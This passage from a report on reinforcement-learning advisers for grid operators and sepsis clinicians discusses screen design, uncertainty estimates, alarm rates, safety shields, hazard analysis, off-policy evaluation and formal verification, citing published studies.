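At 14:00, the engineer sees a task headed "Line overload expected at 14:13". Below it are three options, with invented figures that extend the earlier example:

| | Do nothing | Reconfigure substation | Cut wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide by | – | 14:08 | 14:03 |
| Highest loading at 14:30 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Highest loading after the worst single fault | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
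| Switching actions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Wind output lost | 0 MW | 0 MW | 40 MW |

A small mark shows that the system prefers reconfiguring the substation. At 14:03, the wind column turns grey because that option has expired, so the operator doesn't spend her last five minutes on it. With one click, she can see the parts of the reward, open the substation drawing, or simulate her own plan.

The rows should match what operators care about. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) use four objectives that reflect grid companies' real decisions, including worst-case loading under the N-1 rule and the number of switching actions.

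| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Task with a deadline | Part of Marot and colleagues' design; untested |
| Options side by side | Operators could use a similar table in GridOptions; effect on decisions untested |
| Simulated loadings | Simulated outcomes helped online participants understand virtual drivers; untested with engineers for this purpose |
| Mark on the preferred option | Untested; may encourage over-reliance |
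| Expired options in grey | Untested |
| Parts of the reward, on demand | Reward bars helped lay people identify an agent's priorities; untested with engineers |
| Substation drawing, on demand | Operators used it in GridOptions and skipped it when they knew the switching |
| Simulation of her own plan | Grid companies asked for it; untested on this screen |

### A screen for the patient case

The doctor first sees how blood pressure, lactate and urine output have changed, with each dose of fluid marked on the same timeline. The advice then appears as two lines, "Vasopressor: start" and "Fluid: no more for now". She can accept one and reject the other. Exact doses appear only when she selects a line, because clinicians in the sepsis study often distrusted them. One clinician compared the system's suggestion of 75 mL over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

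Below the advice, the screen compares outcomes for past patients who were about as sick. With the invented records from the earlier example, it might show that 32 of 80 died after a vasopressor and 10 of 20 after more fluid. The counts let the clinician see that few of these patients received more fluid. A label marks the figures as past results rather than predictions for this patient.

The last line is a prompt for her bedside findings. Eleven of the 24 clinicians wanted more bedside information that the system doesn't have, such as the results of an ultrasound scan or of raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help.

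| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Trends over time | Clinicians found similar charts highly usable during design; effect on decisions untested |
| Separate advice on each treatment | Fits how many clinicians negotiated; untested as a display |
| Doses on demand | Untested |
| Outcomes of similar patients | Some clinicians valued comparisons of outcomes; effect on patients unknown |
| Label about past patients | Untested |
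| Question about bedside findings | Clinicians relied on such findings; untested |
| Reminder to reassess within two hours | Fits the practice that clinicians described; untested |

The reminder does not fit the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks. Clinicians were uncomfortable committing to a risky treatment for that long, and some wanted to check the response to fluid after an hour or two. Developers would have to retrain the system with shorter blocks for the screen to offer new advice when the doctor returns.

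## How can a system warn that its own advice is risky?

In the grid case, the engineer's screen shows a single figure for each outcome, such as a highest loading of 0.93 after reconfiguring the substation. The real loading could be higher because the wind may change in a way that even a perfect model could not predict, or because the system may have had too little training on afternoons like this one to estimate the loading correctly.

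Statisticians call chance variation in the world aleatoric uncertainty and a model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) argue that doctors should respond to the two differently, watching the patient closely when the outcome depends heavily on chance and giving the system's recommendation little weight when it has too little data. The engineer has reason to prepare a backup or choose a steadier action when the outcome depends on chance, and to disregard the estimate and run her own simulation when the model lacks knowledge.

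### The average and the worst cases

Suppose a computer simulates two of the engineer's options 100 times each, with different winds and faults:

| | Reconfigure substation | Cut wind |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lost | 0 MWh in 97 runs, 200 MWh in 3 | 8 MWh in every run |
| Average of all runs | 6 MWh | 8 MWh |
| Average of the worst 5 runs | 120 MWh | 8 MWh |

Reconfiguring is better on average but far worse in the worst cases. The table also makes it look better than it is by counting all lost energy equally, even though a megawatt-hour that customers go without does more harm than a megawatt-hour of unused wind.

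The last row is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. For a loss *L* and a worst share α, here 5 per cent, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = q + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(L - q,\, 0)\bigr]$$

where *q* is the loss that marks the start of the worst 5 per cent. For reconfiguring, *q* is 0 and the average excess over it is 6, so the CVaR is 6 ÷ 0.05, or 120. For cutting wind, *q* is 8 and no run exceeds it, so the CVaR is 8. In this example, cutting wind has the lower CVaR for any α below 75 per cent. The grid company still has to decide how much extra average loss it will accept to avoid a rare blackout.

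Action values hide this difference because they are averages, even when reward decomposition splits them into parts. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of returns instead. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its basic equation as

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(s',a')$$

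This resembles the usual rule for action values, but *Z* is a random quantity, and the *D* means that both sides have the same distribution. A common version of the method trains a network to output quantiles, such as the return that 5 per cent of outcomes fall below. For that quantile, training penalises an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Developers can then calculate the CVaR from the lowest quantiles.

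The risk of rare disasters remains hard to estimate. If reconfiguring causes a blackout 3 per cent of the time, about 1 in 21 batches of 100 simulations will contain no blackout, and the engineer would then see a loss of zero in every row.

### When networks disagree

A common way to detect gaps in what a system has learned is to train several networks on different random samples of the same data and compare their estimates. Suppose five networks estimate the value of reconfiguring the substation at 61, 62, 62, 62 and 63 on one afternoon, and at 35, 48, 62, 75 and 90 on another. The average is 62 both times, but the wide spread on the second afternoon gives the engineer little reason to rely on it.

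Festor and colleagues combine this idea with distributional RL to separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\bigr] \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\bigl[\mathbb{E}_\theta(y_i)\bigr]$$

Here *yᵢ* is the estimate of quantile *i*, and θ is a set of weights that the network could plausibly have learned from the data. For example, two networks might each estimate the return in the worse half and the better half of outcomes. If both estimate 0 and 100, the variation comes entirely from chance, and the aleatoric variance is 2,500. If one estimates 20 for both halves and the other estimates 80 for both, the variation comes entirely from the difference between the networks, and the epistemic variance is 900.

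They tested the method in small artificial worlds. When they removed nearly all the training data for one square of a grid, epistemic uncertainty rose there. Aleatoric uncertainty rose when they added a wind that pushed the agent off a cliff 20 per cent of the time, and it rose where the wind mattered most. They also applied the method to a version of the AI Clinician's sepsis problem and found that epistemic uncertainty was highest in rarely visited states. The paper is inconsistent about whether these visits were in the hospital records or in simulated runs of the learned policy.

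Agreement between networks doesn't guarantee that their advice is safe, because confounding in the records can bias all of them in the same way. It therefore seems unwise for clinicians to leave patients "under the care" of the AI when its confidence is high, as Festor and colleagues suggest they could.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee, though a limited one. It turns a model's past errors into a range around its next prediction. For a wind forecast, it could work like this:

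1. Take 99 past forecasts for periods that the model did not train on.
2. Sort their errors by size.
3. Find the 90th smallest error, say 12 MW.
4. Show the next forecast as a range of 12 MW either side.

If conditions have not changed, the new error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so the range will contain the true value at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even for a bad model, although its ranges will be wide.

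But the 90 per cent is an average over all situations. If a fifth of afternoons are stormy, the range could be right every time in calm weather and only half the time in storms. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ranges to current conditions without retraining the forecasting model. The paper reports a better balance between reliable and narrow ranges than the original forecasts and other conformal methods. The guarantee also fails if conditions change, for example when a new wind farm opens.

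Conformal prediction suits wind forecasts better than treatment advice. The true wind output is available within the hour, so developers can keep checking whether it falls within the predicted range. A dose that the doctor did not give has no outcome to compare with the prediction.

A system can also switch to a different controller when its uncertainty passes a threshold. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes an RL agent for local electricity networks that calculates an epistemic score, which measures uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, for each action it selects. The developers set the threshold with data they had kept out of training. When the score passes the threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over and finds the cheapest action within the electricity network's modelled limits. The optimiser doesn't rely on what the agent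 has learned, but it considers only the current step and so doesn't plan ahead.

### Sepsis advice that includes uncertainty

In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) built uncertainty into the choice of treatment. Their system chooses among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor every hour. For each one, it estimates a range of outcomes, the disagreement between its networks, and the probability that clinicians would choose it. It then mixes the expected value with that probability and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The doctor can set how much weight the system gives its own estimate relative to normal practice.

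For patients who later died, the average distribution of predicted outcomes had two peaks as early as 48 hours before death, one for survival and one for death. The mean of that distribution would fall between the peaks and describe neither outcome. The networks also disagreed more as patients deteriorated, partly because such states were uncommon in the training data, so doctors would get the least certain advice when they most needed help.

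The same study shows that agreement between networks could not make up for information missing from the records. Its agents consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians gave them only about 40 per cent of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. Changing the algorithm, or requiring a large share of the networks to agree, gave similar results. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that some families had decided with doctors to stop intensive treatment, and that the records did not include those decisions.

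*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that suggests several treatments with confidence levels and marks those that were rare in the training data. With the mark, the doctor in the patient case would know why to be careful, which a low score alone would not explain.

### States from which patients rarely recover

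A system can also warn about a patient's condition without recommending a treatment. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead end as a state in which a patient will die whatever doctors do next. The paper uses records of past patients to try to identify such states and the treatments that lead to them.

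Their method trains one network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. If the network learned perfectly, an action value of −0.3 would mean at least a 30 per cent chance of death, even with the best possible treatment afterwards. A dead end would have a value of −1 for every treatment. A second network, with a reward of +1 for recovery, provides a check. The method limits how often a policy may choose a risky treatment:

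$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

where *Q*<sub>D</sub> is the first network's value. A treatment with a value of −0.8 should be chosen no more than 20 per cent of the time.

In practice, the flags use a weaker standard than the definition. A patient gets a red flag when the median value across 25 treatments falls below −0.25 in the first network and below 0.75 in the second. The first threshold corresponds to an estimated 25 per cent risk of death for the middle-ranked treatment, so up to 12 treatments might look safer. Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds that best separated survivors from patients who died, and they warn against treating a red flag as proof of a dead end.

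In tests on stored records, 32.6 per cent of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors. If those rates apply to all 2,942 test patients, about 92 of the 105 patients with red flags lasting that long died. A first flag, red or yellow, was a much weaker sign that a patient would die. Of 151 patients whom the researchers followed from at least 24 hours before their first flag to at least 16 hours after it, 77 survived.

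A flag could also become self-fulfilling if doctors gave up on the patient. The researchers' definition of death makes this problem worse because it includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment, so the network may have learned partly to predict these decisions. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the method by itself to deny treatment. They had not tested it at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its warnings.

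Killian and colleagues replaced the average values with CVaR, so that the flags respond to bad outcomes that averaging hides. On records of 6,188 patients, their version raised flags about 10 hours earlier on average. But it also flagged survivors earlier, so some of the gain probably comes from being more cautious about every patient.

They also measured how well each method separated patients who died from survivors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original scored 0.663 and the new version 0.791. But the new version also includes a penalty that lowers the values of treatments rarely seen in the data. Adding only this penalty to the original raised its score to 0.769, so estimating the whole range of outcomes added only another 0.022.

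### Raising an alarm before a blackout

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 round of RTE's grid competition, in which agents had to warn an operator before failing. It attracted 100 participants. Each agent ran a simulated grid, about a third of a standard 118-node network, through 24 one-week scenarios. As in the previous round, an opponent disconnected lines, this time about once a day on average.

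An agent could raise an alarm at any five-minute step and had to name one of three areas. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave the imaginary operator an "attention budget" of at most three alarms. Each alarm reduced the budget by one, which took 16 hours to recover.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, enough time for an operator to study the problem. The paper gives the score for a valid alarm *t* minutes ahead as

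$$100\left(1 - \frac{|35 - t|}{25}\right) \times F$$

where *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a scenario without a blackout scored 100. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. These alarms came 15 to 45 minutes in advance. Most of the missed blackouts followed soon after the opponent disconnected an important line, which left too little time for a warning.

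The agents were poor at predicting where trouble would start. The individual scores in the paper do not fit the printed formula, but they all fit if the fraction is squared. If the squared formula is the one used, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, while random guessing would get about three right.

The winning agent looked ahead to decide when to raise an alarm. It used a neural network to predict how actions would affect the power lines, searched sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the best ones. It raised an alarm only if none of them cleared the overload. The runner-up relied more on rules about current overloads and ran low on its attention budget more often.

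Most alarms did not precede a blackout. The winning agent raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the about 132 days its grids stayed up, and only five blackouts had a valid warning. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then resolved.

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raises an alarm when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The rule gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 with an expert agent that simulated many actions. Adding simulations of further line failures raised these numbers to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the obvious problems itself, so its remaining failures are harder to predict, and better advice could therefore make warnings less reliable.

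The competition did not include human operators, so it could not show whether an engineer would have prevented any of the blackouts after an alarm. The attention budget is an assumption about operators.

### Checking an action before the operator sees it

An independent program, called a safety shield, can test each action and block the dangerous ones, whatever the neural network estimates. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line's loading would exceed 0.98, the shield rejects the action and does nothing instead.

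The results for a 14-node grid after a forced line outage were:

| Controller | Steps survived (of 200) | Average peak loading | Average actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| RL with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level RL with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield helped the ordinary RL agent survive, but did not keep power lines within their limits. This contradicts Malik's claim that the shield guarantees safety regardless of the policy. The shield can block a bad action, but if doing nothing also overloads a line, it has no safe action to offer. The two-level agent did best, but the shield hardly ever intervened, so the result is probably due mostly to the agent's policy.

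On a larger grid, the ordinary agent survived all 200 steps without a shield, which suggests the test was too easy to show any benefit from one. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of what replaces a blocked action and contains a drafting note about missing figures, so its numbers need independent confirmation.

In the grid case, if the loading rises steadily from 0.97 at 14:00, it will reach about 0.982 by 14:05. The shield would reject the choice to do nothing, but do nothing anyway. A useful check for the engineer would simulate at least the full half-hour and the loss of any single line. It should also report when it blocks the system's first choice, because frequent blocks are a sign of a poor policy.

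Hospitals can block a dose above a fixed maximum or a drug the patient is allergic to. Without a reliable patient simulator, they cannot build the same kind of shield.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose a grid system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and one state in 1,000 is dangerous. Its warning system detects 90 per cent of dangerous states and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones.

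| | Per day |
|---|---|
| Dangerous states | 0.288 |
| Correct alarms | 0.26, or one about every four days |
| False alarms | 14.4 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.8% |

Detecting every dangerous state would raise the share of correct alarms only to 2.0 per cent. To make half of them correct, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. In practice, alarms tend to come in clusters because one problem lasts several steps. Grouping each cluster into a single task on the screen would reduce interruptions, but most tasks could still be false alarms.

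Intensive care staff already hear many false alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day across five units over 31 days. They checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89 per cent were false. Staff who hear so many false alarms may respond slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. A sepsis adviser that adds its own alarms could make staff slower to respond to every alarm.

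Too few alarms cause a different problem. Marot and colleagues note that operators who seldom need to intervene can lose track of what is happening and struggle when they suddenly have to take over. A company therefore has to consider its operators' workload when choosing an alarm rate, as part of the hazard analysis before the system is used.

### How to word and draw a risk

Counts are usually easier to reason with than percentages. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems that presented the same information as either probabilities or counts of patients. The doctors reached the right answer 10 per cent of the time with probabilities and 46 per cent with counts. An alarm could likewise display a count, such as "Of the last 100 alarms like this one, 2 were real."

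Describing risk only in words can mislead, because people interpret the words differently. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found that readers took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the 90 per cent or more that the panel intended. Putting the number beside the word reduced the confusion.

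Separate dots can work better than a smooth curve in a drawing. In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) showed people predictions of bus arrival times. Participants estimated their chance of catching a bus somewhat more consistently when the drawing used dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time, than when it used a smooth curve. A similar drawing for the grid case could show 100 dots, with 97 at zero and three at 200 MWh. The engineer would see the possible blackout at once, whereas an average of 6 MWh would hide it. None of these studies tested grid engineers, so the drawing would need a trial in a control room.

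A system's warnings should distinguish between a lack of data and chance. Festor and colleagues sketched a screen that shows doctors a confidence score for the system's knowledge and a separate measure of how much the patient's outcome could vary, but they did not test it. When there is hardly any data, a percentage may suggest more precision than the system has. In the patient case, a plain sentence such as "Only four similar patients in the records received this dose" would be more useful and would let the doctor decide how much those four patients should count.

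## How is the risk of such a system assessed before operators use it?

Before a hospital or grid company decides whether its staff should use the system, it needs to know how the system could cause harm and how often. The best-documented clinical example is *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which examined the AI Clinician's sepsis advice for hazardous doses. Three of the six researchers had helped to develop the AI Clinician.

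### Starting from the hazards

The risk assessment followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Engineers first list the ways the whole system, including its users, could cause harm. They turn each hazard into a requirement for the machine-learning component, then gather evidence that the component meets the requirement from its data, training, tests and deployment. If it doesn't, they change the design and test again.

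In the grid case, one hazard is that reconfiguring the substation overloads a neighbouring line. The requirement might be that no recommended action leaves any line above its limit after a single fault. The developers would have to show that the training data included windy afternoons with equipment out of service, and that the policy met the requirement in those conditions.

According to University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Yan Jia, a safety researcher on the project, noticed that no fixed rule stopped the AI Clinician from recommending an obviously dangerous dose. Doctors disagree about the best dose for a given patient, but they agree that some doses are far too low or too high. The team's clinicians defined four such scenarios, using mean arterial pressure and central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how full the circulation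 is):

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Data points with this condition | Doctors made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
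| C. Untreated lack of fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. Too much fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The records came from MIMIC-III, the database the AI Clinician was trained on. Across 984,269 data points, doctors made one of these decisions 21,489 times (2.2 per cent). The AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times, about 7 per cent less often. It did better in scenarios A, B and D across a range of blood pressure thresholds, but the difference in C was not statistically significant. The doctors' total may contain a misprint, because the counts for the four scenarios add up to exactly 1,000 more, and the overlap between A and C is too small to explain the gap.

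The comparison is also less certain than it looks. The significance test treats every data point as independent, although many come from the same patient. Some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions were probably deliberate. In scenario A, doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps because they judged those patients could tolerate it. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment was being withdrawn, but acknowledge that some remained.

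### What changing the reward achieved

The researchers then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision in the records. The new version would have made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure.

That still leaves one hazardous recommendation in every 52. The system can choose a penalized dose anyway if its estimated benefit is large enough. Another reason may be that the AI Clinician gives the same advice to every patient in a cluster, so a patient with a pressure of 54 may receive a dose that suits the rest of the cluster better. A fixed rule that blocks the four combinations, like the shields described earlier, would eliminate these particular hazards.

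The four scenarios do not cover the patient case. A pressure of 58 mmHg is above the thresholds in A and C, and the patient has received two litres of fluid rather than ten, so the system could pass the test whether it recommended a vasopressor or more fluid. Festor and colleagues also list hazards they left for later, such as giving fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

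They estimated the value of each policy at 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 90 for the retrained version. They expected the retrained version to score lower than the original because its reward includes penalties. But 99.5 is suspiciously high. If the reward still ran from −100 for death to +100 for survival, that value would mean that more than 99 per cent of intensive care patients with sepsis would live.

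### Why past records are weak evidence for a new policy

Such values come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would have performed from records of decisions that other people made. A common method is importance sampling. It gives each patient's record a weight:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment at step *t*, and μ is the probability that doctors would choose it. Multiplying the ratios over all *T* steps gives a large weight to a patient whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. In the weighted version of the method, the policy's estimated value is the average outcome with these weights:

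$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *Gᵢ* is the total reward in record *i*.

If the policy always picks the same action in a given state, any record that departs from it even once gets a weight of zero. Suppose doctors chose the policy's action 30 per cent of the time at each of ten steps. The chance that a record matches throughout is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. In a data set of 17,000 patients, the expected number of matching records is 0.1. If one did match, the policy's estimated value would be that patient's outcome, so it would be excellent or terrible depending on whether the patient lived.

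A policy closer to ordinary practice is easier to evaluate. If doctors had chosen its action 80 per cent of the time, about 1,800 of the 17,000 records would match.

Researchers measure this loss of information with the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all have equal weight, and it falls towards 1 as a single patient's weight comes to dominate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, had 44,894 patients for its evaluation but an effective sample of only 93.6. That is 0.21 per cent, far below the 10 per cent that the paper cites as a practical minimum. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), the effective sample for a neural sepsis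 policy was 1.0 out of 500, so one patient supplied practically the whole estimate.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes two alternatives to importance sampling alone. Direct methods learn a model of what happens next, or of the policy's value, and doubly robust methods combine such a model with importance sampling. A direct method doesn't need matching records, but it has to extrapolate where the records contain few examples of a treatment. Doubly robust estimates are still less reliable when the effective sample is small.

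### The criticisms and the developers' reply

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) used weighted importance sampling on MIMIC-III to estimate the value of the AI Clinician and of a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Both seemed better than the doctors, and the policy of giving nothing looked especially good. No doctor would believe that, so a high score from the same method is weak evidence for the AI Clinician.

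Nanayakkara and colleagues explain that doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so a policy that always does so matches hardly any of those patients' records. Most of the deaths then drop out of the calculation. If doctors leave each of 100 critical patients untreated with a probability of 1 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that the records contain no untreated critical patient, and the estimate would then rest entirely on people who were less ill. Nanayakkara and colleagues also point out that the formula needs the doctors' true probabilities, which nobody knows. They left this kind of evaluation out of their own sepsis study.

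*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* raised the problem in 2018, the year the AI Clinician appeared. It tested four modern estimators on a sepsis policy, including two doubly robust ones, and called all four unreliable for this task.

The AI Clinician's developers answered another critique, by Jeter and colleagues, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They argued that importance sampling provides little evidence where the system and the doctors disagree, regardless of which was right, and that they saw no sign of the system favouring the least sick patients. They also acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their estimate and its confidence interval might be biased. The reply is a reasonable defence against the charge that the error is one-sided. But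 an operator most needs evidence when the system's advice differs from what she would have done, and the developers concede that the method provides little in those cases.

### Checking every path through a model

Formal verification calculates exactly how often a policy leads to a given result in a mathematical model of the disease, without sampling past patients for the evaluation. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied this method to ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III records. The benchmark has 716 patient states and the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of doses. For each state and combination, it gives the probability of every possible next state, including survival and death.

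One question for the software is "What is the highest probability of survival that any policy can achieve?" The answer satisfies this equation for every state *s*:

$$p(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \mathrm{Tr}(s, a, s')\, p(s')$$

where Tr is the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* after treatment *a*, and *p* is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Gross gives a small example. The first treatment leads to survival 30 per cent of the time and otherwise to an intermediate state, from which 80 per cent survive. The overall probability of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.86. The second treatment leads to death 60 per cent of the time and otherwise to the same intermediate state, which gives 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. The best policy therefore achieves 0.86 and the worst 0.32.

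In the ICU-Sepsis model, the best possible policy has a survival rate of 0.8751 and the worst has a rate of 0.633. The lower figure looks too high, since a hospital that deliberately gave every patient the worst possible doses would surely lose more than 37 per cent of them. Doctors seldom gave such doses, so the model is based on little data about how deadly they are.

Gross then trained a neural policy and checked it with COOL-MC, a tool that follows the policy from each state to every state that could come next. The policy's probability of survival was 0.8751, the highest possible. The training almost guaranteed this result, because the network first copied an optimal policy that the software had calculated, and during further training a shield replaced every inferior action with an optimal one.

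The other results are more useful for someone deciding whether to approve the policy. At some point the policy gives 54 per cent of patients the maximum fluid dose without a vasopressor, and 10 per cent the maximum of both. About 22 per cent survive without either treatment. COOL-MC also measured which inputs mattered by removing them from the network and by shuffling their values. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4 per cent of states.

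Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. If so, it could fail in a hospital where doctors give fluid differently. Alternatively, the previous dose may only help the network recognise which of the 716 states a patient is in, because the optimal policy it copied depends only on that state. In either case, a doctor would want to know that the network relies on the previous dose, and its perfect score did not reveal this.

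This kind of guarantee applies to the model, not to the patients. If the true survival rate from the intermediate state in the small example were 60 per cent instead of 80, the best policy would achieve 0.72, but software using the wrong figure would still report exactly 0.86. The probabilities in ICU-Sepsis come from records of treatment between 2001 and 2012, and any confounding in those records affects them too. The model also treats everyone in a group as identical. Gross says that the results should not guide clinical practice.

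Festor and colleagues counted hazardous advice in situations that resulted from doctors' decisions. COOL-MC could still strengthen a hazard analysis by calculating how often the system's own decisions would leave a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor. Gross suggests this calculation but does not report a result.

### Disturbing a grid agent on purpose

Grid developers can run a new policy in a simulator instead of searching for matching records, but choosing what to simulate is difficult. An agent that copes with ordinary days may fail when a sensor sends false readings or an attacker disconnects a line.

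AI4REALNET, the European project on AI for critical networks, tests for robustness and resilience. Robustness is how well an agent keeps performing during a disturbance, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. Suppose two agents normally keep the highest line loading at 0.90 of the line's limit, and both receive false readings for a few minutes. The loading rises to 0.95 with the first agent and stays there for three hours. It reaches 1.05 with the second but returns to 0.90 within ten minutes. The first agent is more robust and the second more resilient. An engineer could accept the second agent's overload on a line that tolerates 20 minutes slightly above its limit, but not on one that disconnects sooner.

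CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes a test framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios covering power grids, railways and air traffic. Programs called perturbation agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures in each field.

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns. CORDIS lists the protocols among the project's results, but no findings from either campaign. Bessa's presentation gives March 2027 as the project's end date and includes a tool for predicting when an agent will fail. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that anyone can now download the project's assistant, but its availability doesn't show that it has passed these tests.

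*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that completed 189 of the 208 test scenarios in that year's AI4REALNET challenge. The controller relied on optimisation and short simulations, and its learned components made no detectable difference, so the result is not evidence of what deep RL adds. One component that improved results deliberately opens certain lines, which reduces redundancy. The paper warns that an attacker able to target a different line could exploit this. A good score against one simulated attacker may therefore not carry over to another.

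The number of scenarios also limits what a test can show. If the 208 test scenarios were a random sample of real conditions, the controller's true success rate would probably lie between 86 and 94 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures happen in fewer than 1 scenario in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure. Running that many in a simulator is feasible, but making them resemble the faults that a real grid will experience is harder.

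Grid companies do not yet have an agreed test. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026) calls for one, partly to improve communication between suppliers and users. The project behind it, GridData, began designing a framework in June 2025. Its subjects include congestion forecasting but not advice on switching. *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026) proposes three stages: specifying requirements, developing the system offline, and running it online under supervision. The system must meet each stage's criteria before moving to the next, so a company would have to state in advance what result would stop the project.

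### What should reach the operator

A list of 62 indicators would not help the engineer in the grid case at 14:00. A one-page summary, read before her shift, could list when to distrust the system and what to do in each case. The grid entries below are invented, while the sepsis entries describe the retrained AI Clinician.

| | Grid adviser | Sepsis adviser |
|---|---|---|
| What was tested | 500 simulated weeks, with single faults and false readings | Past records from one Boston hospital; no patients treated on its advice |
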